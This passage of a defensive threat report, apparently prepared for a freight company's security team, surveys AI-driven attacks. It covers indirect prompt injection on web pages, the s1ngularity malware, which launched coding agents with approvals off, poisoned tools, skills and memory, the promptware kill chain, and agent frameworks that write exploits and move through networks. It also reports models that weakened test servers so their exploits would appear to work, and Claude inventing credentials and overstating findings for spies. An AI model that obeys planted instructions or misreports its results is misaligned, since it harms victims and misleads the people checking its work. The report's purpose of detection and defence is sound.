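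People also copy jokes and protest messages from one another, and some of Forcepoint's examples look like jokes. Sewani classed one as the theft of an API key (a password that programs use), but it also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a security competition. Sewani called another a sophisticated denial-of-service attack, but its author asked for a poem about corn. Google saw mostly individuals running experiments or pranks.

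Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concluded that neither company had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, and Google described the activity as limited in sophistication. But neither company reported a systematic search for common operators, so their lack of evidence is only a weak sign that the attacks were uncoordinated.

A shared payment account is better evidence than a shared phrase that two prompt injections have the same source. Unit 42 found an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal on two sites with similar names, and it lists a single PayPal account for both. One person or group probably ran both sites, though the instruction may have been a prank. Forcepoint's ten examples include one of these sites, so a team that combined the two companies' findings would count that site twice.

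The security company Zscaler has documented two operations that fit the definition better. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers first manipulated search engines so that agents were more likely to find their sites, then hid instructions in parts of the pages that people do not see. One group posed as a source of software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Unlike a copied one-liner, each operation combined a delivery method, a disguise and a way to make money.

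Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were also developing their own injection tools by August 2026. If they sell these tools widely, attackers who have never met will commonly use the same templates. Calder's team should file similar injections as separate cases until it finds a shared account, server or registration that links them.

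### Poisoned packages and the s1ngularity attack

A malicious instruction on a web page works only if the model follows it over the user's request. Attackers can get around this by tampering with something the agent or its owner already trusts, such as a software package, a tool, a skill or the agent's stored memory.

In August 2025 an attacker published poisoned versions of Nx, a popular JavaScript build tool, on the package registry npm. A script in the package ran automatically after installation and collected passwords and access keys. It also checked whether the developer had a command-line coding agent, such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If so, the script started the agent with its approval prompts switched off and told it to search the disk for files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then posted what it had gathered to a new public repository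 in the victim's GitHub account. The attack is called s1ngularity, after the names of those repositories.

The malware already had all the rights of the developer who installed it, so the attacker did not need an agent to break in. Instead, the agent searched the machine, following a paragraph of plain English instructions that it could adapt to each one. This would have left less suspicious code for security software to detect, although the rest of the script was conventional malware.

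Defences that mark outside content as untrusted would not have stopped this attack, because the malware issued its request as the user and the model treated it with the user's authority. The useful traces were on the developer's machine: a package installer that launched a coding agent, an agent running with approvals disabled, and rapid searches through folders unrelated to any project. The most obvious sign was a new public repository that the developer didn't remember creating, but it appeared only after the theft.

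An agent can also install bad code while doing legitimate work. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report from August about documentation on more than 100 websites that referred to potentially dangerous executable content. Many agents that visited the sites installed it automatically, including Hermes, the scaffold used by the operator in Unit 42's DeepSeek case. If nobody owns the source that the documentation names, an attacker may be able to claim it and control what later visitors install. This can happen even if the documentation's author meant no harm and the page contains no injection. Calder would see an agent read a documentation page and then install a package that no one at the company had used before.

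### Poisoned tools, skills and memory

Each tool comes with a description that tells the model what the tool does and when to use it. The scaffold puts these descriptions in the prompt before the task begins, so an attacker who controls one can influence sessions in which the agent never opens a hostile web page. The attacker can also influence the agent through the tool's results. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists an April 2025 demonstration in which a malicious MCP server stole users' conversations with their agents. To investigate such a case, Calder would need a record of which tools were connected to the agent, the text of their descriptions and any later changes, because a tool that was harmless when the team approved it may become harmful after an update.

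A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular job. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous supervision, has a public marketplace for skills called ClawHub. According to Signals Corps, ClawHub blocks skill releases it judges malicious, following a malware campaign known as ClawHavoc. Signals Corps scanned 81,535 skills in September 2026.

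*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw earlier in the year. Analysts matched the behaviour in several incidents to the ATLAS catalogue and diagrammed each attack's steps. They then looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. A control at a chokepoint can stop several attacks that begin differently. In Calder's case, a poisoned skill and a hijacked web session might both end with the agent running a command on its host machine, so limiting that permission would help against both. Some of the incidents MITRE studied may have been demonstrations by security testers, which ATLAS also accepts.

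Some agents save facts about a user or project and add them to later prompts, so a single exposure to malicious text can have lasting effects. This is called memory poisoning. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that the agent relies on weeks later in an unrelated task. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and one of the four demonstrations used poisoned memory.

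The long delay makes these attacks hard to investigate. Calder's agent may send a payment to the wrong account a month after it read the poisoned page. The team can connect the two events only if the agent's memory records when the agent saved each entry and what it had been reading. Deleting the bad entry matters as much as blocking the page, because the agent can repeat the mistake without reading the page again.

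### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for ways to stop it at each one. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, proposed a kill chain for promptware, their term for prompts that work like malware by abusing an application's language model and its permissions. They argue that the term "prompt injection" covers only the first stage and leads defenders to neglect the others.

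Some of their seven stages differ from those of an ordinary intrusion. Privilege escalation means getting the model to do something it would normally refuse. Reconnaissance comes after entry, when the prompt makes the model report which files and tools it can reach. Command and control means the attacker can keep sending new orders, which requires persistence and an agent that fetches content from the internet. Attackers can skip or combine stages.

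Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Nearly all of them were demonstrations by researchers against real products. The table compares those demonstrations with attacks by criminals and other outsiders.

| Stage | Demonstrated by researchers | Seen in real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Web pages, emails, calendar invitations and code repositories | GTG-50020 injected instructions into an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox |
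| Privilege escalation | Role-play, false authority and ways around approval steps | Common wording in live web injections, but with few confirmed successes |
| Reconnaissance | A prompt that explored an application's data and tools, August 2024 | s1ngularity's malware had coding agents search for secrets |
| Persistence | Instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory, September 2024 | No criminal case among the 36 |
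| Command and control | ChatGPT, October 2024; Microsoft Copilot, January 2026 | No criminal case among the 36 |
| Lateral movement | Morris II, a worm that copied itself between email assistants, March 2024 | No criminal case among the 36 |
| Actions on objective | Data theft, running code and control of smart-home devices | GTG-50020 stole model providers' keys; a player took $47,000 from the Freysa agent |

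Two of the real cases fit the scheme only loosely. The s1ngularity attack, which is not among the 36, began with a poisoned package and involved agents only partway through. Freysa was a public game in which players tried to talk an agent into releasing its prize money. The loss was real, but the organisers had invited the attempt. GTG-50020, the criminal group that Anthropic investigated, provides the strongest case of injection leading to theft, but it attacked further targets with its own agents rather than spreading a prompt from one victim's agent to another.

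Brodt and colleagues describe a steady evolution towards longer attacks. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and early 2026. The total is 22, although their abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and their introduction gives 15. The share rose only from 58% to 71% after 2024, and it largely reflects what researchers chose to attempt. The number of stages is also a poor measure of damage, because a refund fraud against Calder would need only two or three, while a five-stage worm in a laboratory does no damage.

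The scheme is still useful as a checklist of what to look for after an injection. If Calder finds a hijacked session, it should check whether the agent saved anything to memory, repeatedly contacted an unfamiliar address or passed the text to another agent. Brodt and colleagues add that once a prompt gets an agent to run code, attackers usually switch to conventional malware for remote control. From then on, the evidence is on the host machine and in its network traffic, and the agent's memory may look clean.

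### Preconditions and traces

Each technique depends on a particular permission or habit, so a defender can rule out some techniques before searching any logs. The traces below are starting points for investigation, since legitimate activity can also produce most of them.

| Technique | Precondition | Observable trace |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted in a web page | The agent opens public pages and has a tool that can cause harm | A tool call that doesn't fit the task, soon after a page fetch; suspicious text in the saved copy of the page |
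| Instruction in an HTTP header | The scaffold passes headers to the model | A header addressed to AI systems in the stored response |
| Instruction in an email, invitation or shared document | The agent reads outside messages and acts without approval | A payment, outgoing message or data lookup that the sender's request doesn't explain |
| Message aimed at an AI reviewer | The reviewer's approval takes effect without a second check | An approval that conflicts with other checks; the message in the submitted file |
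| Malware that starts the victim's coding agent | A coding agent is installed and can run with approvals off | A package installer launching an agent; broad file searches; an unexpected public repository |
| Documentation that points to unowned code | The agent can install software by itself | A first-time package installation just after the agent read a documentation page |
| Poisoned tool or skill | Staff or agents can add or update tools without review | A changed description or file; connections from the tool to a new address |
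| Poisoned memory | The agent can save memories while it handles outside content | A memory entry created in such a session; the same false fact in later, unrelated tasks |
| Remote control through a prompt | The agent keeps the attacker's instructions and can fetch internet content | Repeated requests to one address that none of the user's tasks explain |

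## Automated scanning for vulnerabilities and exploitation

An attacker's own agent leaves traces in web server and firewall logs, mixed with the ordinary scans that reach every public server each day.

### What a model adds to a scanner

An ordinary vulnerability scanner works through a list of known flaws. For each one, it sends a prepared request and compares the reply with a pattern its developers wrote. If the reply doesn't match, perhaps because the owner has redesigned the login page, the scanner records nothing. Exploits, the pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, are often just as rigid, and one written for a particular version of a program may fail on the next.

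A model can process an unfamiliar reply, identify a product name in an error message and select what to try next. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used two open-source agent tools, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker paired HexStrike with a memory system that stored the agent's findings about the target's machines. The agent used this record to determine on its own when to search for more of the target's web addresses and when to check which ones responded. Strix looked for weaknesses and tested whether they were real.

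A model can also choose between flaws, as the Hermes agent did when it gave up on Langflow and moved to n8n, and it can fix its own exploits. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, watched a Chinese-speaking group it calls UAT-10147 use a model to refine exploits over several attempts, adjust them when something failed and check that they worked. The group's server held a list of about 170,000 web addresses. Talos calls the operation "semi-autonomous", which seems right because people still directed the work.

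Attackers can also use a model to find vulnerabilities by studying patches. If a new version of a program adds a check on the length of a file name, the old version presumably lacked one, so an attacker can look for a way to send it a name that is too long. Researchers have compared versions by hand for many years, but a model can do it for many products at once. Every machine that has not yet installed the update is a possible target. Security teams use the term N-day for a flaw that has already been published or patched but is still present on many systems.

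Some groups use models to build a stock of exploits before they choose a victim. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude that gives the model examples to reason from, drawn from more than 85,000 flaws reported to WooYun, a Chinese bug bounty platform, between 2010 and 2016.

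### The zero-day of May 2026

In the same May report, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not know about, so no patch exists. Several well-known criminal groups had planned to use the exploit in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. The attacker still needed a valid password, so the script would have been most useful to someone who had already stolen a batch of them.

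Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, but its published evidence is stronger for the writing. The script had long explanatory comments, tidy textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had made up. It would look much the same if a person had found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script.

The type of flaw gives some support to the other half of the claim. The developer had written an exception into the code that wrongly trusted certain requests. Fuzzers, which feed malformed input to software and watch for crashes, tend to miss this kind of mistake because nothing crashes. A model can compare what the developer apparently intended with what the code allows. Google adds that models still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

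Nobody has confirmed a victim. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with it. Both explanations could be true. The vendor has since issued a patch.

### A harvesting operation built in under six hours

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covered the second quarter of the year. In one case, an attacker, probably motivated by money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to steal other people's passwords and keys. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot, one prompt and a set of written instructions. Text files prepared in advance served as playbooks for scanning and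 collecting. ITPro reports that planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours, and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that thousands of credentials were stolen.

The agents fixed their own failures and switched between IP addresses without an operator. The traffic came from the first victim's cloud, so it looked legitimate to the organisations that received it. The first victim had a better chance of noticing the activity, because its own servers had begun to scan other organisations' systems.

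The six hours do not include the initial break-in or the writing of the playbooks. Attackers can reuse good playbooks, so later campaigns might take even less time. Google did not regard this case as fully autonomous. SiliconANGLE reports that, as of that edition, the company had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. The nearest attempt came from an allegedly China-linked espionage group that asked Gemini to design an automated framework for the early stages of an intrusion. The group was still trying to build it when Google disabled its accounts and other assets.

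### exploit_agent

Google changed its position ten weeks later. On 16 November, a new edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, reported a system called exploit_agent. Investigators had found it on an exposed staging server, a machine where an attacker prepares tools and stores stolen data.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system that connected several agents to a mix of commercial models and models running on the operator's own hardware, where no provider could cut off access. When the developers of a popular web application announced a patch, the agents compared the old and new code, looked for the flaw that the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it.

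The server also held data stolen from victims and more conventional tools, including scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a network and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an attacker run commands on a web server. One script removed webshells that rival attackers had left. Data about the victims pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

Google named no group or state. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attribution to Russian speakers rests on Russian-language comments in the code. One comment, in a configuration file, was an instruction to enter the keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in a chat. Such comments are decent evidence that somebody on the project could read Russian but poor evidence of nationality, and an attacker can copy code or plant comments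 to mislead.

Google claimed less autonomy for the system than some of the coverage did. According to its report, attackers had automated two steps, finding a flaw and exploiting it, "without a human in the loop". Otto's opening paragraph extends this to every stage of the intrusion, but a person must at least have built the system, supplied the keys and decided which applications to watch. Otto also does not trace the stolen data to exploits that the agents wrote, and some of it could have come from the password-guessing scripts on the same server. The operator called the project a "pilot", and Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

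The September statement no longer holds, even on the narrow reading. In the six-hour operation, a person broke in first and the agents followed playbooks, whereas the exploit_agent system used a patch to work out what to attack and launched the attack itself. It is harder to tell how much attackers in general changed in those ten weeks, because the new evidence comes from one server accidentally left unprotected, and a similar system could have been running on a better-protected server in the spring.

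Google expects others to copy the approach because it takes few resources to set up and is easy to extend with new exploits. It says such frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and code that defenders can recognise.

### CyberStrikeAI and other campaigns at scale

TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, examined three servers that attackers targeting Japanese organisations had left open, and found that the level of AI use differed on each. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the results.

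One attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for security testing. In a short period in October 2026, it divided the work among 44 agents, whose tasks included finding weaknesses, setting up remote control, stealing data and writing reports. It could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. TrendAI identified at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, that had undergone "validation activity". The tool had filed a report on each in the same format, with an index of evidence. Validation presumably means testing whether a weakness was real, so Calder's team should record the 19 as targets and leave the count of break-ins blank. The number of agents is little evidence of skill, since a developer can split the same job among few agents or many.

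A person led the second operation, which lasted 24 days in August and September, and used a model to plan faster and write tools. In one intrusion, this attacker entered a mapping server that still had its default password, and took land and commercial records, Windows passwords and email. In the third operation, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October against network equipment from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha. TrendAI found nothing to suggest that the same operator was behind all three operations.

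The clearest theft of the three came from a human-led attack through a default password. TrendAI's researchers conclude that AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, has said much the same.

CloudSEK, a security company, found an operator who ran several coding agents with every safety approval switched off and directed them over Telegram. The operator's files covered 3.4 million hosts and contained more than 12,000 records of administrator accounts that the attacker had created on WordPress websites. If the records are genuine, this operator was far more successful than the one behind the Hermes campaign, whose agent broke into nothing. The records do not show that a model made a separate decision for each account, because once an agent has written a script that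 works, an ordinary program can repeat it on every site with the same weakness.

The cost can also be low. Belfiore (2026), in *Pour 5000 dollars, un hacker s'introduit dans plus de 100 sites d'entreprises* ("For $5,000, a hacker breaks into more than 100 company sites"), reports an October campaign against sites linked to companies including Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins. The attacker wrote fewer than 100 characters of instructions, and the agents worked for 23 hours. At $5,000 in total, the campaign cost less than $50 per company. The headline says the hacker broke into the sites, but the article's summary says only that the hacker gave agents the job of breaking in, and its social media text describes the companies as "targeted". The figure is therefore better supported as a cost per attempt than as a cost per successful break-in.

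### Speed and quality in the PHP case

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, released emergency updates for two critical flaws that could let a stranger take control of a server. The industry watched to see how fast attackers could use AI to turn the patches for the flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, into working attacks. According to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026), word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

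Google counted hundreds of purported exploits within days, most of them non-functional and probably written by AI. About ten hours after the announcement, Taylor's blog post *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (2026) put the number on GitHub in the thousands and argued that none worked on a standard PHP installation.

Taylor's explanation applies to any exploit that a model reports having tested. Most of the published attacks needed a server that already let visitors name a file for it to run, which is a severe flaw by itself. Taylor found that in some cases the model had added such a flaw to the test server and then reported success, with a transcript that looked convincing to the person who had asked for the exploit. Taylor advises setting up a standard server and running the exploit by hand rather than having a model test it.

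Cloudflare counted millions of attempts against real servers, but that figure includes every use of a broken exploit. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that on 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack. The next day Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, cited dozens of experts who said the same and argued that most available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had announced a successful attack and then withdrawn the report. Some of the attempts came from botnets, networks of hijacked machines that routinely try new exploits, with or without AI.

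By 26 October, within a week of the patch, attackers had successfully exploited a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. The title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* indicates that there had been no large-scale attacks. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. This is compatible with Taylor's account, which was written on the first day and concerned standard PHP servers rather than firewalls.

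AI was useful to people who could check its output. *PHP2Shell*, a newsletter (Popular AI, 2026), reports that AI helped researchers turn flaws that had survived for years into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs. The same kind of tool gave less careful users hundreds of exploits that did nothing. A system like exploit_agent falls somewhere between these two cases. It runs its exploit against a real target that it cannot weaken in advance, so the result shows whether the attack works, and a failure has little consequence for the operator.

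For Calder Freight, a published exploit is a reason to look closely at a flaw, but it doesn't prove that attackers can use the flaw. The team should test the exploit on an unmodified copy of its own system. If the exploit is broken, a detection rule written straight from it would produce alerts about attacks that could never have worked, and could miss a working attack.

People still disagree about whether the shutdowns were an overreaction. In hindsight, many sites could have stayed online and patched over the next day or two, but their owners did not know that on 21 October. Greig notes that Amazon later found attack attempts dating from 17 October, four days before the patch.

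### Counts of exploited zero-days

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reports a total of 90 for 2025, which is consistent with that average. The record annual total was 100, which is also about eight per month.

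The high number of zero-days in August was probably not due to chance alone. If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, chance would produce 22 or more about once in 440 months. However, they do not turn up independently, because an attacker may combine several flaws in one attack and one investigation can uncover a whole set. August was also singled out because it was the most extreme month, and the most extreme month of any year will look unusual.

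Even if the rise is real, the counts do not show that AI caused it. Google includes a flaw if somebody maliciously exploited it before a patch was publicly available, regardless of how the attacker found it. The May exploit is a rare case in which investigators had evidence of a model's involvement. Defenders also use AI to search for flaws and examine old logs, so they may be discovering attacks they would have missed in 2025. Google warns that its annual figures may not include every case and can change as past incidents come to light.

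exploit_agent could not have added to the count in its usual way of working, because it waits for a patch. An attacker who became ten times faster at exploiting N-days would leave the zero-day figures untouched. The counts could therefore understate one effect of AI while people use them to overstate another.

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of discovery and exploitation, which goes further than the counts do. According to Markovic's summary of the September data, disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. AI-assisted searching is a plausible reason for the extra disclosures, but if exploits only rose in proportion, attackers may not have become any better at turning a given flaw into an attack. Better evidence would come from recovered exploits with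 signs of their origin, or from the time between each patch and the first working attack.

### Twelve hours instead of seven days

In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Francis deSouza, an executive at Google Cloud, argued in April that AI will eventually make software harder to exploit but that the transition creates "a critical window of risk" (deSouza, 2026). That window covers the whole period in which developers repair old code. Each new patch also opens a much shorter window, which a company can estimate.

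Suppose Calder has 400 servers running an application that has just received a critical patch, and 40 of them face the internet. All the figures in this example are invented. Calder patches at a constant rate with a mean of seven days, which means that in any hour every remaining server has the same chance of getting the update. The share still exposed after *t* days is then

e^(−*t*/7)

The share of servers still vulnerable is e^(−0.5/7), or 93%, after 12 hours and e^(−1), or 37%, after seven days. If an exploit arrives after a week, about 147 servers are still vulnerable, and 15 of them face the internet. If it arrives after 12 hours, 372 are vulnerable, including 37 that face the internet.

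Calder's first thought might be to patch faster. Doubling the speed, so that the mean falls to three and a half days, helps a great deal against the later exploit and hardly at all against the earlier one:

| Calder's approach | Internet-facing servers exposed after 12 hours | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, mean of 7 days | 37 | 15 |
| Random order, mean of 3.5 days | 35 | 5 |
| Internet-facing servers first, same overall pace as the first row | 12 | 0 |

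Patching the internet-facing servers first works better. At the original pace, Calder's staff patch about 28 servers in the first 12 hours. If all 28 are among the 40 that face the internet, only 12 of those remain, and the team can put them behind a login or disconnect them until they are patched. The team would finish all 40 in about 18 hours with no extra staff.

The PHP case suggests correcting for exploit quality. Suppose the chance that somebody has a working exploit is 10% after 12 hours and 80% after a week. With random patching, the expected number of internet-facing servers within reach of a working attack is about 4 after 12 hours and 12 after a week, so Calder would be wrong to relax after the first day. The low early odds also affect how much disruption to accept. Disconnecting a little-used test server causes almost none, while taking the customer website offline for a day may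 cause more than the risk justifies.

Servers with automatic updates are patched first, and a few forgotten machines may never be patched, so the real patching rate is not constant. The formula gives about 1% of servers still exposed after a month, or about five of Calder's, but a company that has lost track of old equipment could easily have more. An agent that searches the whole internet may find those machines before their owner does.

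### Traces of automated scanning and exploitation

An agent pauses while the model reads each set of results, so its requests may arrive in bursts, with the content changing between bursts. A successful attack may also cause the victim's server to send outbound traffic. *Open Directory Stages NGINX Rift and Ghost CMS Exploits* describes an attacker in June 2026 whose exploits made each victim's server look up a domain name that the attacker controlled. The attacker could tell from the lookup that the exploit had run. The lookup also left a record in the victim's network logs that is more informative than the thousands of failed attempts around it.

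If several of the traces below come from the same source within an hour, a model is more likely to have been involved, but a defender should investigate a successful break-in whether a person or a model carried it out.

| Trace | How an agent can produce it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of varied requests from one source | The model reads each set of replies and picks another tool | A conventional scanner with a long list of tests; an authorised tester |
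| Retries that adapt to errors | The model reads the error message and corrects its request | A person debugging an exploit, usually more slowly |
| Attempts at flaws in products the target does not run | The framework tries whatever exploits it has, because failures are cheap | Botnets and ordinary scanners, which do this constantly |
| Requests copied from a published exploit that does not work | The attacker runs model-written code without testing it | Researchers and curious amateurs trying the same code |
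| Probes for a flaw within hours of its patch | Agents compare the old and new code | Human researchers; a leak before the patch; security companies counting exposed machines |
| The same sequence of tests from changing addresses | The framework switches addresses automatically | A botnet or a commercial proxy service |
| A server looking up an unfamiliar name just after a strange request | The exploit reports back that it has run | An authorised scan; a feature that fetches links |
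| A company's own cloud servers scanning strangers | An intruder has installed agents there, as in the six-hour operation | A misconfigured monitoring tool; conventional malware |
| A new webshell, or the disappearance of an older one | Scripts install the attacker's webshell and remove a rival's | A human intruder; a clean-up by the company's own staff |
| A recovered script with textbook comments and an invented severity score | A model wrote it | An honest developer or tester who also uses a model |

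## Intrusions and lateral movement run by agents

A successful exploit usually gives an attacker access to one machine, which rarely holds the money or data the attacker is after. Moving from there to the rest of the network can take skilled people days or weeks, and some attackers now use agents for much of that work.

### How intruders move through a network

Suppose an intruder has broken into the server behind Calder Freight's customer website. The intruder first lists the machines the server can reach and the accounts on them. The intruder then looks for a credential, which is anything that proves an identity to a computer, such as a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that a program presents instead of logging in again). The website has to look up parcels, so its configuration file contains the password to the shipping database. The intruder uses it to log in to the database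 server and repeats these steps. There, an administrator has left a key to the backup system, which can reach every machine in the company.

Sometimes a new account has too few rights to be useful, so the intruder has to gain more through another flaw or a better credential. Security teams call this privilege escalation.

Calder's firewall may not raise an alert, because the credentials are genuine and the connections run between the company's own machines. The best sign is a login that makes no sense for the account, such as the website's database account connecting to the backup system.

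Human attackers move through a network slowly, mostly because every network is different, and the delay gives defenders time to notice them. The attackers have to read configuration files, guess what a server with a cryptic name does and work out which password opens which system.

### Worms and agents

A computer worm avoids the delay by running one script, perhaps an exploit and a list of common passwords, on every machine it reaches. It can cross a network in minutes, but it stops wherever the script doesn't work.

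An agent goes through the same cycle as a human intruder, with a model choosing each step based on the results of the last. It can find the password in Calder's configuration file even if the format is unfamiliar, write a command to log in with it, and try another route if the login fails. The scaffold can also start a separate agent for each new machine, so one intruder can explore ten branches of a network at once.

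Agents make mistakes that a worm can't. An agent may record a password as working when it doesn't, and base its next steps on that error. Agents can also be easy to detect. If an agent finds 40 passwords and tries each one on 200 machines (invented figures), it makes 8,000 login attempts, nearly all of them logged as failures. A patient human attacker would try the three most likely combinations and might go unnoticed.

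### GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes what agents did at each stage of real intrusions. Anthropic investigated GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, for ten days from mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it found them. The group's roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

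The operators built their framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used MCP to connect it to tools for running remote commands, controlling a browser and checking whether an exploit had worked. Most of these tools were open-source programs that security testers already use. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as testing whether a password was valid, and gave them to separate agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

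| Stage | Work done by agents | Decisions made by people |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Very little | Choosing the target; inventing the cover story |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | Mapped the target's systems, found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit (1–4 hours in Anthropic's example) | Approving the break-in (2–10 minutes) |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials, tried them on databases and other internal systems, recorded what each one opened | Reviewing the credentials; authorising access to especially sensitive systems |
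| Data theft | Searched databases, created a hidden account, sorted the data by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approving what to take (5–20 minutes) |
| Handover | Wrote up the attack in files that another operator could continue from | Apparently passing the access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests. At its peak the framework made several requests per second, faster than a person could type. The report doesn't define a unit of work, and the share would differ under other measures. In the two timed examples, people account for about 3 to 5% of the hours if their shortest times are paired with the agents' shortest times and their longest with the agents' longest. People still chose every target and could have stopped each attack at several points.

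Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false password is easier to catch because it fails at the next login, whereas an exaggerated claim about a document's importance can waste hours of an analyst's time.

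### The dispute over the evidence

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported objections from outside researchers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else got flattery, refusals and nonsense. This misreads the figure, which measures the agents' share of the work, not how often they succeeded or complied. But Anthropic's own account of agents inventing results fits Tentler's experience quite well.

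Ars Technica also pointed to the low success rate and asked whether the group would have broken into more organisations with traditional methods. Nobody outside the group can answer that. A spy agency might accept many failures if each attempt takes little staff time and one success gives it access to a government ministry, but Anthropic published no figures on cost.

Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Other critics compared AI with Metasploit, a toolkit that has packaged exploits for decades without making attacks much more severe. Anthropic agrees that the group relied on common tools, but argues that AI let a few people direct more work. Metasploit runs the exploit its user selects, whereas these agents also decided where to try the stolen passwords. Even so, the case offers no evidence that the agents were stealthier or more skilled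 than people.

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's account, and this was its most serious problem. The company named no victims and published no addresses, file hashes or session logs, so independent evidence would have to come from victims' machines.

### A ransomware attack in under ten hours

Evidence of that kind came the following September, from a different attack. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransomware case that Unit 42 investigated for the victim. The attacker entered through a public API (an interface that programs use to exchange data) and had an agent map the company's internal services. Other agents searched its code repositories and found passwords and tokens that developers had written into the code. Some of those tokens gave access to the secrets manager, the system that stored the company's most important credentials, including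 the master administrator's.

The attacker then obtained keys to the company's cloud accounts by abusing the system that automatically builds and releases its software. With those keys, the agents could use the company's own AI models for the rest of the attack. They also tried to hide backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud setup, but a rule against unapproved changes to those files stopped them.

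The intrusion used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques and took less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human testers would have needed about two weeks. If that means 80 working hours, the agents were at least eight times faster. Counting every hour in the two weeks, they were at least 34 times faster, partly because human testers stop work at night. The number of techniques is a better measure of breadth than of difficulty, since ATT&CK gives routine actions their own entries, and Unit 42 found no zero-day among the techniques used.

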